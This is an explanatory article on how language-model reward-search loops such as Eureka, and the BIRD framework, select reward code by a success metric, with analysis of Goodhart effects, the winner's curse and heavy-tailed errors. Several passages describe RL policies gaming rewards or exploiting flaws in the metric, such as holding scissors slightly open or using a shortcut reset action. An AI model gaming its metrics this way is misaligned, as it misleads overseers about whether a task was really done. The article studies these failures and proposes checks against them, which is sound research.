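# How selecting generated reward code by its training results turns the success metric into a target

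## How a reward-search loop works and where selection enters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. For a robot hand, the policy is usually a neural network that converts joint angles and object positions into motor commands many times a second. The policy acts in an environment, which in most research is a physics simulator, and a recorded episode of it acting there is called a rollout. At each step, code called the reward function (R) turns the current situation and the chosen action into a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the network, often over millions of steps, to maximize the sum of these numbers.

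Human experts used to write R, but since 2023 researchers have increasingly given the job to language models, which work in a loop. The model writes a batch of reward functions, a policy trains on each, a score ranks the trained policies, and the model revises the reward function that produced the best one. The score is the success metric, F, which many papers call the fitness function. Although no policy trains on F, the loop still optimizes for it by keeping whatever scores high on F and discarding the rest. A policy that scores high by exploiting a mistake in F survives the ranking just as well as one that scores high by doing the task.

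### Why designers do not simply reward success

The obvious reward for a task, one point for success and nothing otherwise, is sparse and hard to learn from. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained robots to drive to a target without hitting anything. Their true objective was 1 if the robot came within a set distance of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy that starts out moving more or less at random in a large space may never reach the target, in which case every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from.

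A dense reward gives the agent a reward or penalty at every step. Chiang and colleagues built one from six terms: a fixed penalty per step, the remaining distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from the nearest obstacle, and a bonus for reaching the goal. Designers call this practice reward shaping.

Simple measures have a second problem besides sparseness. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there are many ways to do well on such a measure, some of them bad. A simulated humanoid rewarded for distance travelled may run with flailing arms or roll along the ground. So the designer trains a policy, watches it, adds a term for energy spent or for an upright torso, changes the weights, and repeats the process until the humanoid moves acceptably.

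A badly chosen dense reward can teach a policy to collect the shaping terms and ignore the task, or to end the episode early. The designer therefore ends up with a reward R that is good to learn from and a separate success metric F that is good to judge by. Both differ from the intended behaviour, meaning what the designer wants the policy to do, and F captures that only in part.

### The reward design problem

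Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation formal. The reward is what an agent learns to collect. The fitness is the yardstick by which evolution, or an engineer, judges how the agent gets on. The best reward function is then whichever one leads its learner to the highest expected fitness, and it need not look anything like the fitness. In the notation of later papers, the problem is to find

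R* = arg max over R of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

A is the training procedure, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy. F grades that policy. E is an average over training runs, needed because the network starts from random weights and explores at random, so the same R can give a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next. Each run has a seed, the number that fixes its randomness. The procedure A includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment, which together are called the learning context, so a reward function can only be optimal for a particular learner in a particular environment.

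Singh and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature gained one point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned fixed values to the four combinations of hungry and thirsty, on creatures with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A function that rewarded only being fed did very poorly. The best one gave a reward of -0.05 per step for being hungry and thirsty but -0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalized thirst. Ranking reward functions by how well their learners ate had favored those that made drinking rewarding, even though drinking itself earned no fitness.

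Exhaustive search is practical when a reward function is a table of four numbers. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which breeds small programs by varying the ones that score best. On the same grid, with the same two inputs, an evolved reward function beat the best of the 3,240, and adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little. Niekum also distinguished this approach from earlier work on shaping, which had looked for adjustments that leave the best policy unchanged. An evolved reward defines a new problem whose solution may also solve the original one. Without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, only the score used to select R ties it to the task. In a fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) argued that such searches should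 help most where environments vary or change over time, or where the agent has little time to learn.

AutoRL, the system in both Google papers above, went back to tuning numbers. People wrote the reward terms, and an optimizer picked the weights. In the 2019 experiments, Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per search, a hundred at a time, and scored each over 50 rollouts. The optimizer used the scores so far to choose the next weights. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, one version of this beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489%. Their videos also show an early warning sign in a humanoid that was supposed to get up off the floor. It repeatedly jumped and fell when the weights were chosen for the benchmark's standard score. When they were chosen for height reached, it rose steadily to just above a kneel.

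### Eureka, line by line

Template tuning can only reweight terms that a person has already thought of, and program search needs many evaluations. Language models that write code offered a way to avoid both limitations. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write whole reward functions in Python for 29 simulated robot tasks. There was reason to expect demand for this, since the paper cites a survey in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error.

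The algorithm is short.

1. The inputs are a description of the task in words, the part of the environment's source code that defines what the policy can observe, some general tips on writing rewards, and F. The designers withhold any reward code that came with the environment. F is a black box that returns a score for a policy.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, independently of one another. Some crash. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
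3. Each working function gets one full training run with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at the task's default settings. F then scores the result. The pseudocode has a single line for this, s = F(R), and that line conceals an entire training run.
4. The function with the highest score wins the iteration. The other fifteen drop out.
5. A script writes a text summary of the winner's training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of each reward component at points along the way, and the value of F at the same points. The prompt advises GPT-4 to start afresh if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or discard any component that hardly moves. From this GPT-4 writes the next 16.
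6. If the iteration's winner has beaten the best score so far, it becomes the new record holder. After five iterations the search returns the record holder.

A candidate is a reward function being tested, and it is judged by the policy trained on it. The inner loop trains one policy on one candidate, while the outer loop generates, ranks and revises candidates. Ma and colleagues ran the outer loop five times from scratch for each task and used the best of the five results. At full size, that makes 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidates per task.

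Steps 4 and 6 differ because the search keeps the best score from all iterations but generates the next batch from the winner of the latest one, even when an earlier iteration produced a better function. The model's context holds only that latest winner and its summary.

An example from the paper shows what the summary does. A robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and F counted consecutive successes. The first winning reward had one component, for rotation, which levelled off early in training while F kept climbing to a maximum of 9.29. GPT-4 judged the rotation term adequate and added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The new version scored 10.43. But the penalty it wrote is largest just above a threshold speed of 5 and shrinks to almost nothing by a speed of 6, so fast spins are barely penalized. Eureka judges the code by its score,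 which rose, and has no step that compares the code with its description.

The component statistics seem to help. When Ma and colleagues cut the summary down to the values of F alone, average normalized scores on the nine tasks of one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. They did not report a test that kept the statistics and removed F.

### One iteration on a button

This loop involves dozens of design choices, and papers that changed them also changed the simulator, the language model and the training budget, which made their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, addresses this by putting 14 published methods into one implementation called BIRD. Each method becomes a short configuration file that specifies how to generate candidates, screen them, train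 policies, evaluate them and select among them. Two of the 14, including Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, are simplified. BIRD's version of Eureka keeps the five iterations but generates eight candidates in each instead of 16, so a search trains 40 policies.

In one iteration of an actual run, the task was to press a button in Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the checks for working code. Each then trained its own policy for a million steps. The best candidate, A, produced a policy that succeeded in 89% of test episodes, while the worst, H, produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept A and dropped the rest. It then showed the model how A's components, with names such as reach, press and center, had changed over training, and the model revised A into A′.

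The same model wrote all eight functions from the same task description, and all were valid code. Only training distinguished them, which is a strong reason to use a loop. But each function was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of A's lead over the next-best functions came from its code and how much from a lucky seed.

### Where F enters

In the button example F appears to act once, when A wins. Across the methods in BIRD it acts in many more places.

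- It ranks the candidates in each iteration. Eureka keeps only the top one. REvolve, a method that maintains several small populations, draws parents according to fitness and admits a new candidate to a population only if it scores at least that population's average.
- It goes back to the language model as feedback. This can happen without any ranking: a method called CARD writes one reward at a time and never ranks, but it does report success rates to the model that writes the next one.
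- It can screen candidates before training. CARD checks whether a new reward function scores stored successful rollouts above failed ones, and on Meta-World the label "successful" comes from the benchmark's own success flag.
- It can choose the checkpoint, that is, the moment in training at which a policy counts. In both of the reward reflection examples that Ma and colleagues print, the candidate's score equals the highest value F reached at any time during training. BIRD also offers a rule that leaves F out, taking the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward.
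- It can pick the network that later policies start from. ROSKA, another of the 14, begins each new training run from a blend of random weights and the best policy of the previous round, so what F selected carries over in the weights as well as in the code.
- It chooses among restarts. Eureka's five searches per task are five more draws, and the best one stands for the method.
- It supplies the final result. Eureka retrains its winning reward function several times before reporting a number, but the number is still F.

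People also select from outside the loop when they choose how to configure it. BIRD's developers chose their recipe by comparing the mean task success of 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. They used these success scores to choose between configurations, but the language model that ranked candidates inside each search never saw them.

Some searches have a model rate video frames of the policy instead of using F, and the same list applies to them with that rating in place of F.

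### Why the pressure is hard to see

Selection pressure is the push towards high F that comes from keeping high-scoring candidates and discarding the rest. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear where an engineer would normally look for an objective.

One such place is the learning signal. During training, the algorithm uses R alone to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each of the network's weights to collect more reward. F often has no gradient. In Eureka's cabinet-opening task, for example, F is a yes-or-no test of whether the opening has passed 0.39. Ranking by F can still steer five generations of code because it requires only scores that can be put in order.

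The reward code itself also need not mention F. GPT-4 was given the values that F returned and could write any function of the robot's state. The winning reward functions don't generally move closer to the benchmark's own objective either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far each iteration's best reward function lay from the reference reward, the hand-written one that ships with the environment. The distance measure treats two rewards as identical if they favour the same policies. Over ten Meta-World tasks and four search methods, the distance fell significantly between the first and last iteration in one of 40 combinations and rose in ten. How close a reward function came to the reference also had almost no relation to how well its policy scored (a rank correlation of −0.08). Ma and colleagues had earlier found that a few of their best rewards were negatively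 correlated with the human-written ones. A reviewer who finds sensible terms for reaching and pressing in the winning code can therefore correctly conclude that the inner loop trained the policy to reach and press, but learns very little about why this candidate was selected over the others.

A gap in F can therefore shape the outcome even if nobody intends it and no code is written to exploit it. Suppose F gives full marks to some odd movement that doesn't do the task. If just one candidate among dozens produces that movement by accident, it scores well and wins, and the next batch is based on it. This is partly offset because the model writes every candidate from a description of the real task, so most proposals start out roughly right. How far selection can still move the result away from the task depends on how many candidates there are and how widely their scores vary.

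The formula for the reward design problem shows three ways a winning score can differ from what the designer wanted. The formula averages over training runs, but the search ranks each candidate on a single noisy run, so a lucky candidate can score above its true quality. The search also holds the training procedure A fixed, so the reward function it selects may perform differently in other learning contexts. Finally, the search uses F as the goal, and F can differ from the intended behaviour.

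## How strongly keeping the best candidate optimizes the metric

One Eureka search picks the best of 80 trained policies, or of 400 counting all five restarts, and BIRD's smaller version picks from 40. Choosing from more candidates optimizes F more strongly, but ten times as many candidates give far less than ten times the optimization, and much of that optimization can come from selecting lucky training runs.

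### Best of n

Optimization strength is easiest to measure when the search never revises its reward functions. The model writes n reward functions independently, and the search trains one policy with each and keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest F. Language model researchers call this best-of-n because they use the same method to pick the best of n answers to a prompt.

The natural comparison is with simply using the first reward function the model writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, has a short derivation here. Only ranks matter, so describe each candidate by its percentile u, its standing among everything the model might have written. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence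 is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

| Candidates (n) | Divergence in nats | Chance of outscoring one fresh draw | Winner's expected lead over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.8 |
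| 40 | 2.7 | 98% | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 99% | 2.4 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 3.0 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Its values grow very slowly as the number of candidates increases. Going from 40 candidates to 400 takes ten times as many training runs and raises the winner's expected lead from 2.2 standard deviations to 3.0.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the divergence formula, which papers on language models had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, but it can be far too high when outcomes tie. The paper gives the example of a fair coin where heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. However many times the coin is tossed, the best possible result is heads, which a single toss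 gives half the time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Ties of this kind matter in reward search because many success metrics can't go above 100%. If half the candidates produce perfect policies, they tie on F and the tie-breaking rule picks the winner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a modest learning algorithm on Meta-World because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Selection pressure therefore depends on the task and the learner as well as the number of candidates, and is weak when the task is easy.

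### Why revision falls outside the formula

The formula assumes that every candidate comes from the same distribution. This is true of Eureka's first 16 candidates but not the next 16, because GPT-4 writes those with the first winner and its training record in its prompt.

Selection compounds over rounds. Each batch of 16 can add up to 1.8 nats, relative to what the model would have written from the same parent without selection. Five rounds can add up to 9.2 nats, relative to a search that picks each parent at random, while a single batch of 80 can add only 3.4. In a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that their basic model applies a single cutoff, and they list evolutionary selection, where each generation grows out of the last one's survivors, as an important separate form of selection pressure.

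Counting candidates does not capture the other consequence. The model is given the values of F and revises its code to raise them, so it can write a reward function that it would almost never have produced on the first attempt. The figures of 3.4 nats for one Eureka search and 5.0 nats for the pooled restarts therefore do not measure Eureka's actual optimization pressure. They apply to a search without feedback over the same number of policies.

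Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and bin packing. The models that optimized well made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on variations of what already scored well. Producing more novel candidates did not predict a better final score. None of the tasks was reward design, but if the pattern carries over, later candidates in a reward search are close variations of earlier high-scoring ones and keep whatever made those score well, including any behaviour that F rewards by mistake.

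### The winner's curse

Even if F measured exactly what the designer wanted, the winning score would still be too high. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus the luck of one training run, and choosing the highest score favours both quality and luck. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The effect is more commonly called the winner's curse, a term from auctions.

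In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their values are unbiased, with normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper replaced some of the simulated figures but kept this pattern.

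As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model's reward functions have true success rates, averaged over many training runs, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A single run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the search keeps the best of 40.

Variances add, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.112. The best of 40 normal draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's observed score averages 0.50 + 2.16 × 0.112 = 0.74.

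Its true success rate is much lower. Only a fraction of the variation in scores comes from real differences between reward functions:

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2

With normal distributions, the same fraction of any candidate's measured lead over the average is real, in this case a fifth. The winner leads by 0.24, so about 0.05 of its lead is real and its true score is about 0.55. The search has therefore picked a reward function that is only somewhat better than average, although its measured score is outstanding. A noiseless search over the same 40 candidates would have found one with a true score of 0.61.

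Spending the same 40 training runs differently changes the report much more than the result.

| Candidates × seeds | Winner appears to score | Winner is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 20 × 2 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 10 × 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 5 × 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The true values in the last column differ by less than 0.01. Trying fewer candidates lowers the chance of finding a good one, but averaging over seeds makes a good one easier to recognize, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel. With 10 candidates and four seeds each, the reported score is too high by about 0.05 instead of 0.19. With 400 candidates and one seed each, the reported score rises to 0.83, but the true score rises only to 0.57.

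The best balance between candidates and seeds depends on the ratio of noise to real differences. If training were very repeatable, extra seeds would add little and 40 × 1 would be the best choice. Someone running a search can estimate the ratio with little compute by training one reward function on several seeds and comparing the spread of those scores with the spread across candidates. The same measurements can be used for the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which pulls each estimate back towards the average in proportion to its noise. In the example, the correction lowers 0.74 to 0.55 without further training. It assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which isn't true of success rates close to 0 or 1, so retraining the winner on fresh seeds is the safer check.

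Eureka's habit of scoring each candidate at its peak adds to the bias, because it puts another best-of-several choice underneath the choice between candidates.

### Dividing the gain between intended and unintended behaviour

Fresh seeds remove the effect of luck on the score, but they don't correct a mistake in F. If F gives a higher score for something the designer did not want, a policy that does it will get that higher score on every seed.

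To see how much of the search's effort such a mistake can absorb, write a candidate's average score as

F = V + X

where V is how well its policy does what the designer intended and X is everything else that F counts. Suppose that V and X vary independently across candidates and that both are normal. The arithmetic of the winner's curse then applies again. Every source of variation takes a share of the winner's lead in proportion to its variance.

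Suppose the true standard deviation of 0.05 among the same 40 candidates splits into 0.04 for V and 0.03 for X (the squares add, so 0.0016 + 0.0009 = 0.0025). The winner's apparent lead of 0.24 then consists of about 0.19 from luck, 0.03 from intended behaviour and 0.02 from unintended behaviour. Retraining reveals the part due to luck, but the remaining lead of 0.05 is fully repeatable, and more than a third of it comes from unintended behaviour.

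Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They consider this unavoidable for any inexact metric. The effect is fairly mild, since V still rises as the search gets larger, but by less than F does.

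The mildness depends on V and X being independent. If candidates with more unintended behaviour tend to do less of the task, V's share of the lead shrinks. It turns negative when the correlation between V and X falls below −σ_V/σ_X, where the σ's are their standard deviations. That can only happen if X varies more than V. Every extra candidate then makes the expected result worse, even though the distributions are not unusual. This could happen with a running robot if F measures only speed and the fastest gaits are the least stable. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines different strengths of the law without assuming independence.

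### Heavy tails

The picture can also change for the worse when V and X are independent. What decides it is how often X takes extreme values.

A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are so rare that a very high F almost always requires a contribution from both X and V. A heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces enormous values, because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If X is heavy-tailed, a very high F most likely comes from an enormous X and an ordinary V.

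*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for the average V among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, this average also grows without limit if X has light enough tails and V has no upper bound. But if X has heavy tails and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

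*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (one kind of heavy tail), stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it sharply worse, until it is back at its unselected level. Among the top scorers, score and goal become negatively correlated. This happens because, under a power law, the larger the value an error has exceeded, the more it is expected to exceed it by. A candidate that is poor at the task needs a larger error to reach the selection threshold, so if it gets there, it overshoots by more on average. The very highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to poor candidates.

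Under their rule of thumb for power-law errors, if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, keeping less than the top 14% may already be harmful. By the same formula, keeping the best one in 40 would require a correlation of about 0.9997. The rule does not apply in another of their cases, where the goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error. There, harm begins only when selection is much stricter than that. If the goal has the thicker tail, strict selection on the score works extremely well.

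They also ran a small simulation of a system that recommends content to a user, in which the metric underestimated how easily the user gets hooked. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, so most people would call it a good proxy. The version that scored highest on the metric scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score any version reached on that goal was 56,539.

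In reward search, F often has a maximum, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic limit. They also tested two models that score text and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. That finding doesn't show that scores on a robot benchmark have light tails, because a flaw in the simulator or the scoring code could raise a score far more than any real improvement would.

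A ceiling on F also helps less than it seems to. In another invented example, this time without noise, ordinary candidates have true success rates around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but one reward function in a hundred trains a policy that exploits a mistake in F. That policy gets a perfect score of 1 without doing any of the task, so it is selected whenever it is among the candidates.

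| Candidates | Chance that the exploit wins | Winner's expected success at the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.53 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 80 | 55% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.01 |

In this example, the best search size is about five. Nothing in F goes above 1, but the result still follows the pattern El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived, a small gain followed by a collapse. A rare error that is large compared with the differences between honest candidates produces this pattern. The example leaves out revision, which would make the result worse, because a search that finds the exploit in its first round bases every second-round candidate on it.

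A search should therefore save the scores of all its candidates, not just the winner's. Ordinary selection produces a winner that scores slightly above many other candidates. A winner far above the rest may be a real breakthrough, but a rare exploit would look the same, so someone should watch its rollouts before the next round begins.

### Wide searches and deep ones

With a fixed number of training runs, a search can make many first attempts or revise repeatedly. In theory, repeated revision has an advantage. A revised reward function can inherit its parent's real quality, along with its unintended behaviour, but not its luck, because each revision gets a new training run. In the example with 16 candidates per round, the true success of each round's winner is about 0.04 above its batch's average. If each new batch averaged the previous winner's true success and varied as widely as the first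 batch, five rounds would bring true success to about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best of 80 first attempts. X would account for over a third of that gain as well.

Eureka's results seem to favor revising reward functions over sampling more first attempts. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 reward functions with no revision, the same number that two normal iterations produce. These scored lower than two iterations did on both of their benchmarks. Ma and colleagues concluded that sampling more at the start can't replace the evolutionary search.

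*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested the question more thoroughly and got a less clear answer. It ran Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates, split into anything from a single round of 80 to 80 rounds of one. After the first 16 candidates, how they were split made no visible difference on seven of the tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst and more iterations did better.

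Even that advantage is hard to find once all 80 candidates are used. One round of 80 candidates, generated without feedback, scored 0.01 higher on average than Eureka's five rounds of 16. On the three hardest tasks it scored 0.04 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.10. Starting with large rounds and moving to smaller ones, or the reverse, also made little difference.

The two findings may not conflict. Eureka's test used 32 candidates and GPT-4, and one of its two benchmarks consists of hard two-handed tasks where a first attempt often fails. The later paper's main experiments used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, and published methods already solved most of the ten Meta-World tasks. Feedback plausibly matters most when first attempts are poor and there are too few of them for one to succeed by luck. The later paper also reports diminishing returns from extra iterations,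 and suggests this is because most reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. That would break the assumption behind the 0.70 above, because batches that only adjust weights probably vary less than the first batch did, so selecting the best candidate gains less.

Both tests are weakened by comparing arrangements on the same quantity that the search maximizes. In the Meta-World test, each point on the curve is the best success rate among the first 16 candidates, with each candidate scored at its best moment in training. A wide search whose candidates vary more will also benefit more from luck. So the flat curves show that the arrangements reach similar values of F, but not whether the winners would be equally good when retrained or equally close to the designer's intent.

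### What the reward code reveals

On Meta-World, the winning reward code did not look more like the benchmark's own objective with each round, even though selection pushes steadily towards F. The details of that measurement matter for anyone who hopes to audit a search by reading the code it produces.

The measure, called EPIC, removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, then correlates two reward functions over a sample of situations. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, random reward functions had a distance of 0.65 from the reference on the Meta-World tasks, compared with about 0.2 for three of the four search methods and about 0.3 for the fourth. On a second set of simulated robot tasks, the methods had distances between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random functions. So the generated rewards resemble the reference, and they do from the first iteration.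 The model gets this resemblance from the task description, and selection then raises the score without making the rewards more like the reference.

Closeness to the reference was no better a predictor of scores on this second set than on Meta-World (a rank correlation of +0.08), though on individual tasks the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction.

The situations sampled for this measurement came from policies that already did the task competently. An exploit takes a policy into other situations, where two reward functions can disagree completely even if they agree closely wherever a good policy goes. A small EPIC distance is therefore no evidence that a reward function is safe to optimize.

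Ma and colleagues took every situation a policy encountered while training on a Eureka reward, computed both that reward and the human-written one, and correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on more complex tasks.

One of the few negatively correlated rewards, at −0.26, is for turning an object in a robot hand to a target orientation. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs leaves the orientation the same. Yet when the object is exactly on target, the rotation term gives about 1.65 under one choice of signs and 1 under the other, and it also gives 1 when the object is 180 degrees off. A comment in the code describes another term as a measure of how far the fingertips are from the object, but that term gives its maximum for any fingertip more than 0.1 away, so a separate penalty has to draw the fingers back in.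 A careful reviewer would send this code back as buggy, but the reward's advantage over training directly on F was 1.45 times that of the human-written reward.

Ma and colleagues present such rewards as discoveries that run against human intuition. They may be right, but the search could also have kept a faulty reward function because its policy happened to score well, for reasons nobody has traced. The code and the score are consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires looking at what the policy does.

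Reading a reward function's code can catch a plain error or a term that rewards something dangerous. It is a poor way to detect selection pressure, because the pressure acts on the choice between candidates and a single candidate contains no trace of that choice. It is better to compare the winner with the reward functions that lost to it. If the winner differs from the runner-up only in a few weights but scores far higher, luck is the first thing to suspect, and training with both again on the same set of fresh seeds will usually show whether that was the cause. If the lead survives, the next step is to compare rollouts of the two policies to see what the winner's policy does to score higher.

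## Choosing the success metric: what selection does with anything it leaves out

Selection by F works very well against reward functions that encourage something other than the task, because the policies trained on them get a low F and the search drops those candidates. Failures that F does not measure have no effect on the ranking, so the search can keep a candidate that has them if it scores well.

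### Failures that F removes

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Causal Reward World Models*. A pair of simulated robot hands had to open some scissors, and a language model included the scissors' opening as a component of the reward. The policy learned to hold the scissors slightly open, which earned reward at every step without completing the task.

They also counted how often this happens on the 20 two-handed tasks that Eureka's developers had used. Of the reward functions Eureka generated, 10.4% produced policies that earned high reward while failing the task. Another 21.2% gave no useful signal, so reward and success both stayed near zero throughout training. For URDP, a search method that tunes a reward function's numbers separately from its structure, the shares were 4.7% and 12.6%.

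These percentages are only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues do not say how many reward functions they counted, what levels of reward and success qualified as gaming, or how they assigned the labels. They were also presenting a competing method, which writes rewards without a search loop. They do not report the same percentages for that method.

The figures also describe all generated candidates, before selection. On these tasks F is the success rate, so a policy that collects reward but fails the task loses to any candidate that sometimes succeeds. If the two failure rates applied equally and independently to every candidate, 31.6% of candidates would be useless, and the chance that all 16 in a batch would be useless is 0.316^16, or about one in 100 million. Failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, where a whole batch can fail, but selection still removes most of them.

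The count also can't include failures of F itself. Yang and colleagues identify gaming by a gap between reward and success, so a policy that met the success condition in an unwanted way would look like a good result.

The same gap can serve as a warning sign that takes little compute to check. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, train each candidate briefly on small grid puzzles and flag it if the mean reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2. The language model then gets a warning and rewrites the function. In one puzzle, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without a shaped reward and 97.6% with rewards revised after this and similar warnings. Much of the gain also appeared when the prompt just listed the common failures, so the warnings account for only part of it.

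F can only reject behaviour that occurs during the search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a search over twelve numbers and no language model. The reward function gave an agent four internal "needs" and rewarded it for reducing them through events such as picking up an object or opening a door. The search ranked candidates by task success on two grid puzzles. Metoyer then gave one of those puzzles a new action that set all the needs to zero, and retrained agents on it with the winning reward function. Using this action on the first step gave an agent as much reward as it could get from the needs in a whole episode.

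Average success over the training run fell from 0.829 without the reset action to 0.136 with it, with 20 seeds per condition. Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the reward's formula before running the test. The failure shows clearly in task success, but the search had never ranked candidates in an environment that contained the shortcut.

### What two people saw in the rollouts

Failures outside F are harder to count because someone has to look for them. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated 257 clips covering 22 tasks. Each clip showed one episode of a policy from one of the search methods compared. They used five-point scales for completion (whether the policy achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method each clip came from.

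| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: arm tasks | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple running, swimming, balancing and reaching | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: caring for a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

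The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but apparently for opposite reasons. On Assistax, people were more generous than the benchmark. The clips showed the arm reaching the patient and holding a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, which the benchmark measured. On HumanoidBench, people were much harsher than the benchmark, because it rewards upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. The video was therefore weaker evidence than the metric on Assistax, but a designer who saw only the two correlations might distrust both metrics equally.

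Some policies completed the task in a way that neither rater would have wanted. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings. A metric that measures only completion can't distinguish those 11 from the other 64. The study chose clips to cover a range of benchmark scores within each task, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how often a search's winner behaves oddly.

Across the 214 clips rated for naturalness, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the benchmark score (0.71 on Meta-World and 0.29 on Assistax). The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion, which partly explains the weak correlation.

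### Which score did the ranking

We can connect any of this to selection only if we know which number ranked the candidates. In these experiments, that number often differed from the one reported in the results. The table shows the ranking signal for Eureka and the four other methods that rank by a benchmark signal.

| Tasks | Ranks candidates | Reported for each method | Compared with human ratings |
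|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Success flag | Success flag | Success flag |
| Gym MuJoCo | Reference reward | A physical quantity, such as distance travelled | The same quantity |
| Assistax | Reference reward | Share of steps with the tool on target and a contact-force condition met | The same share |
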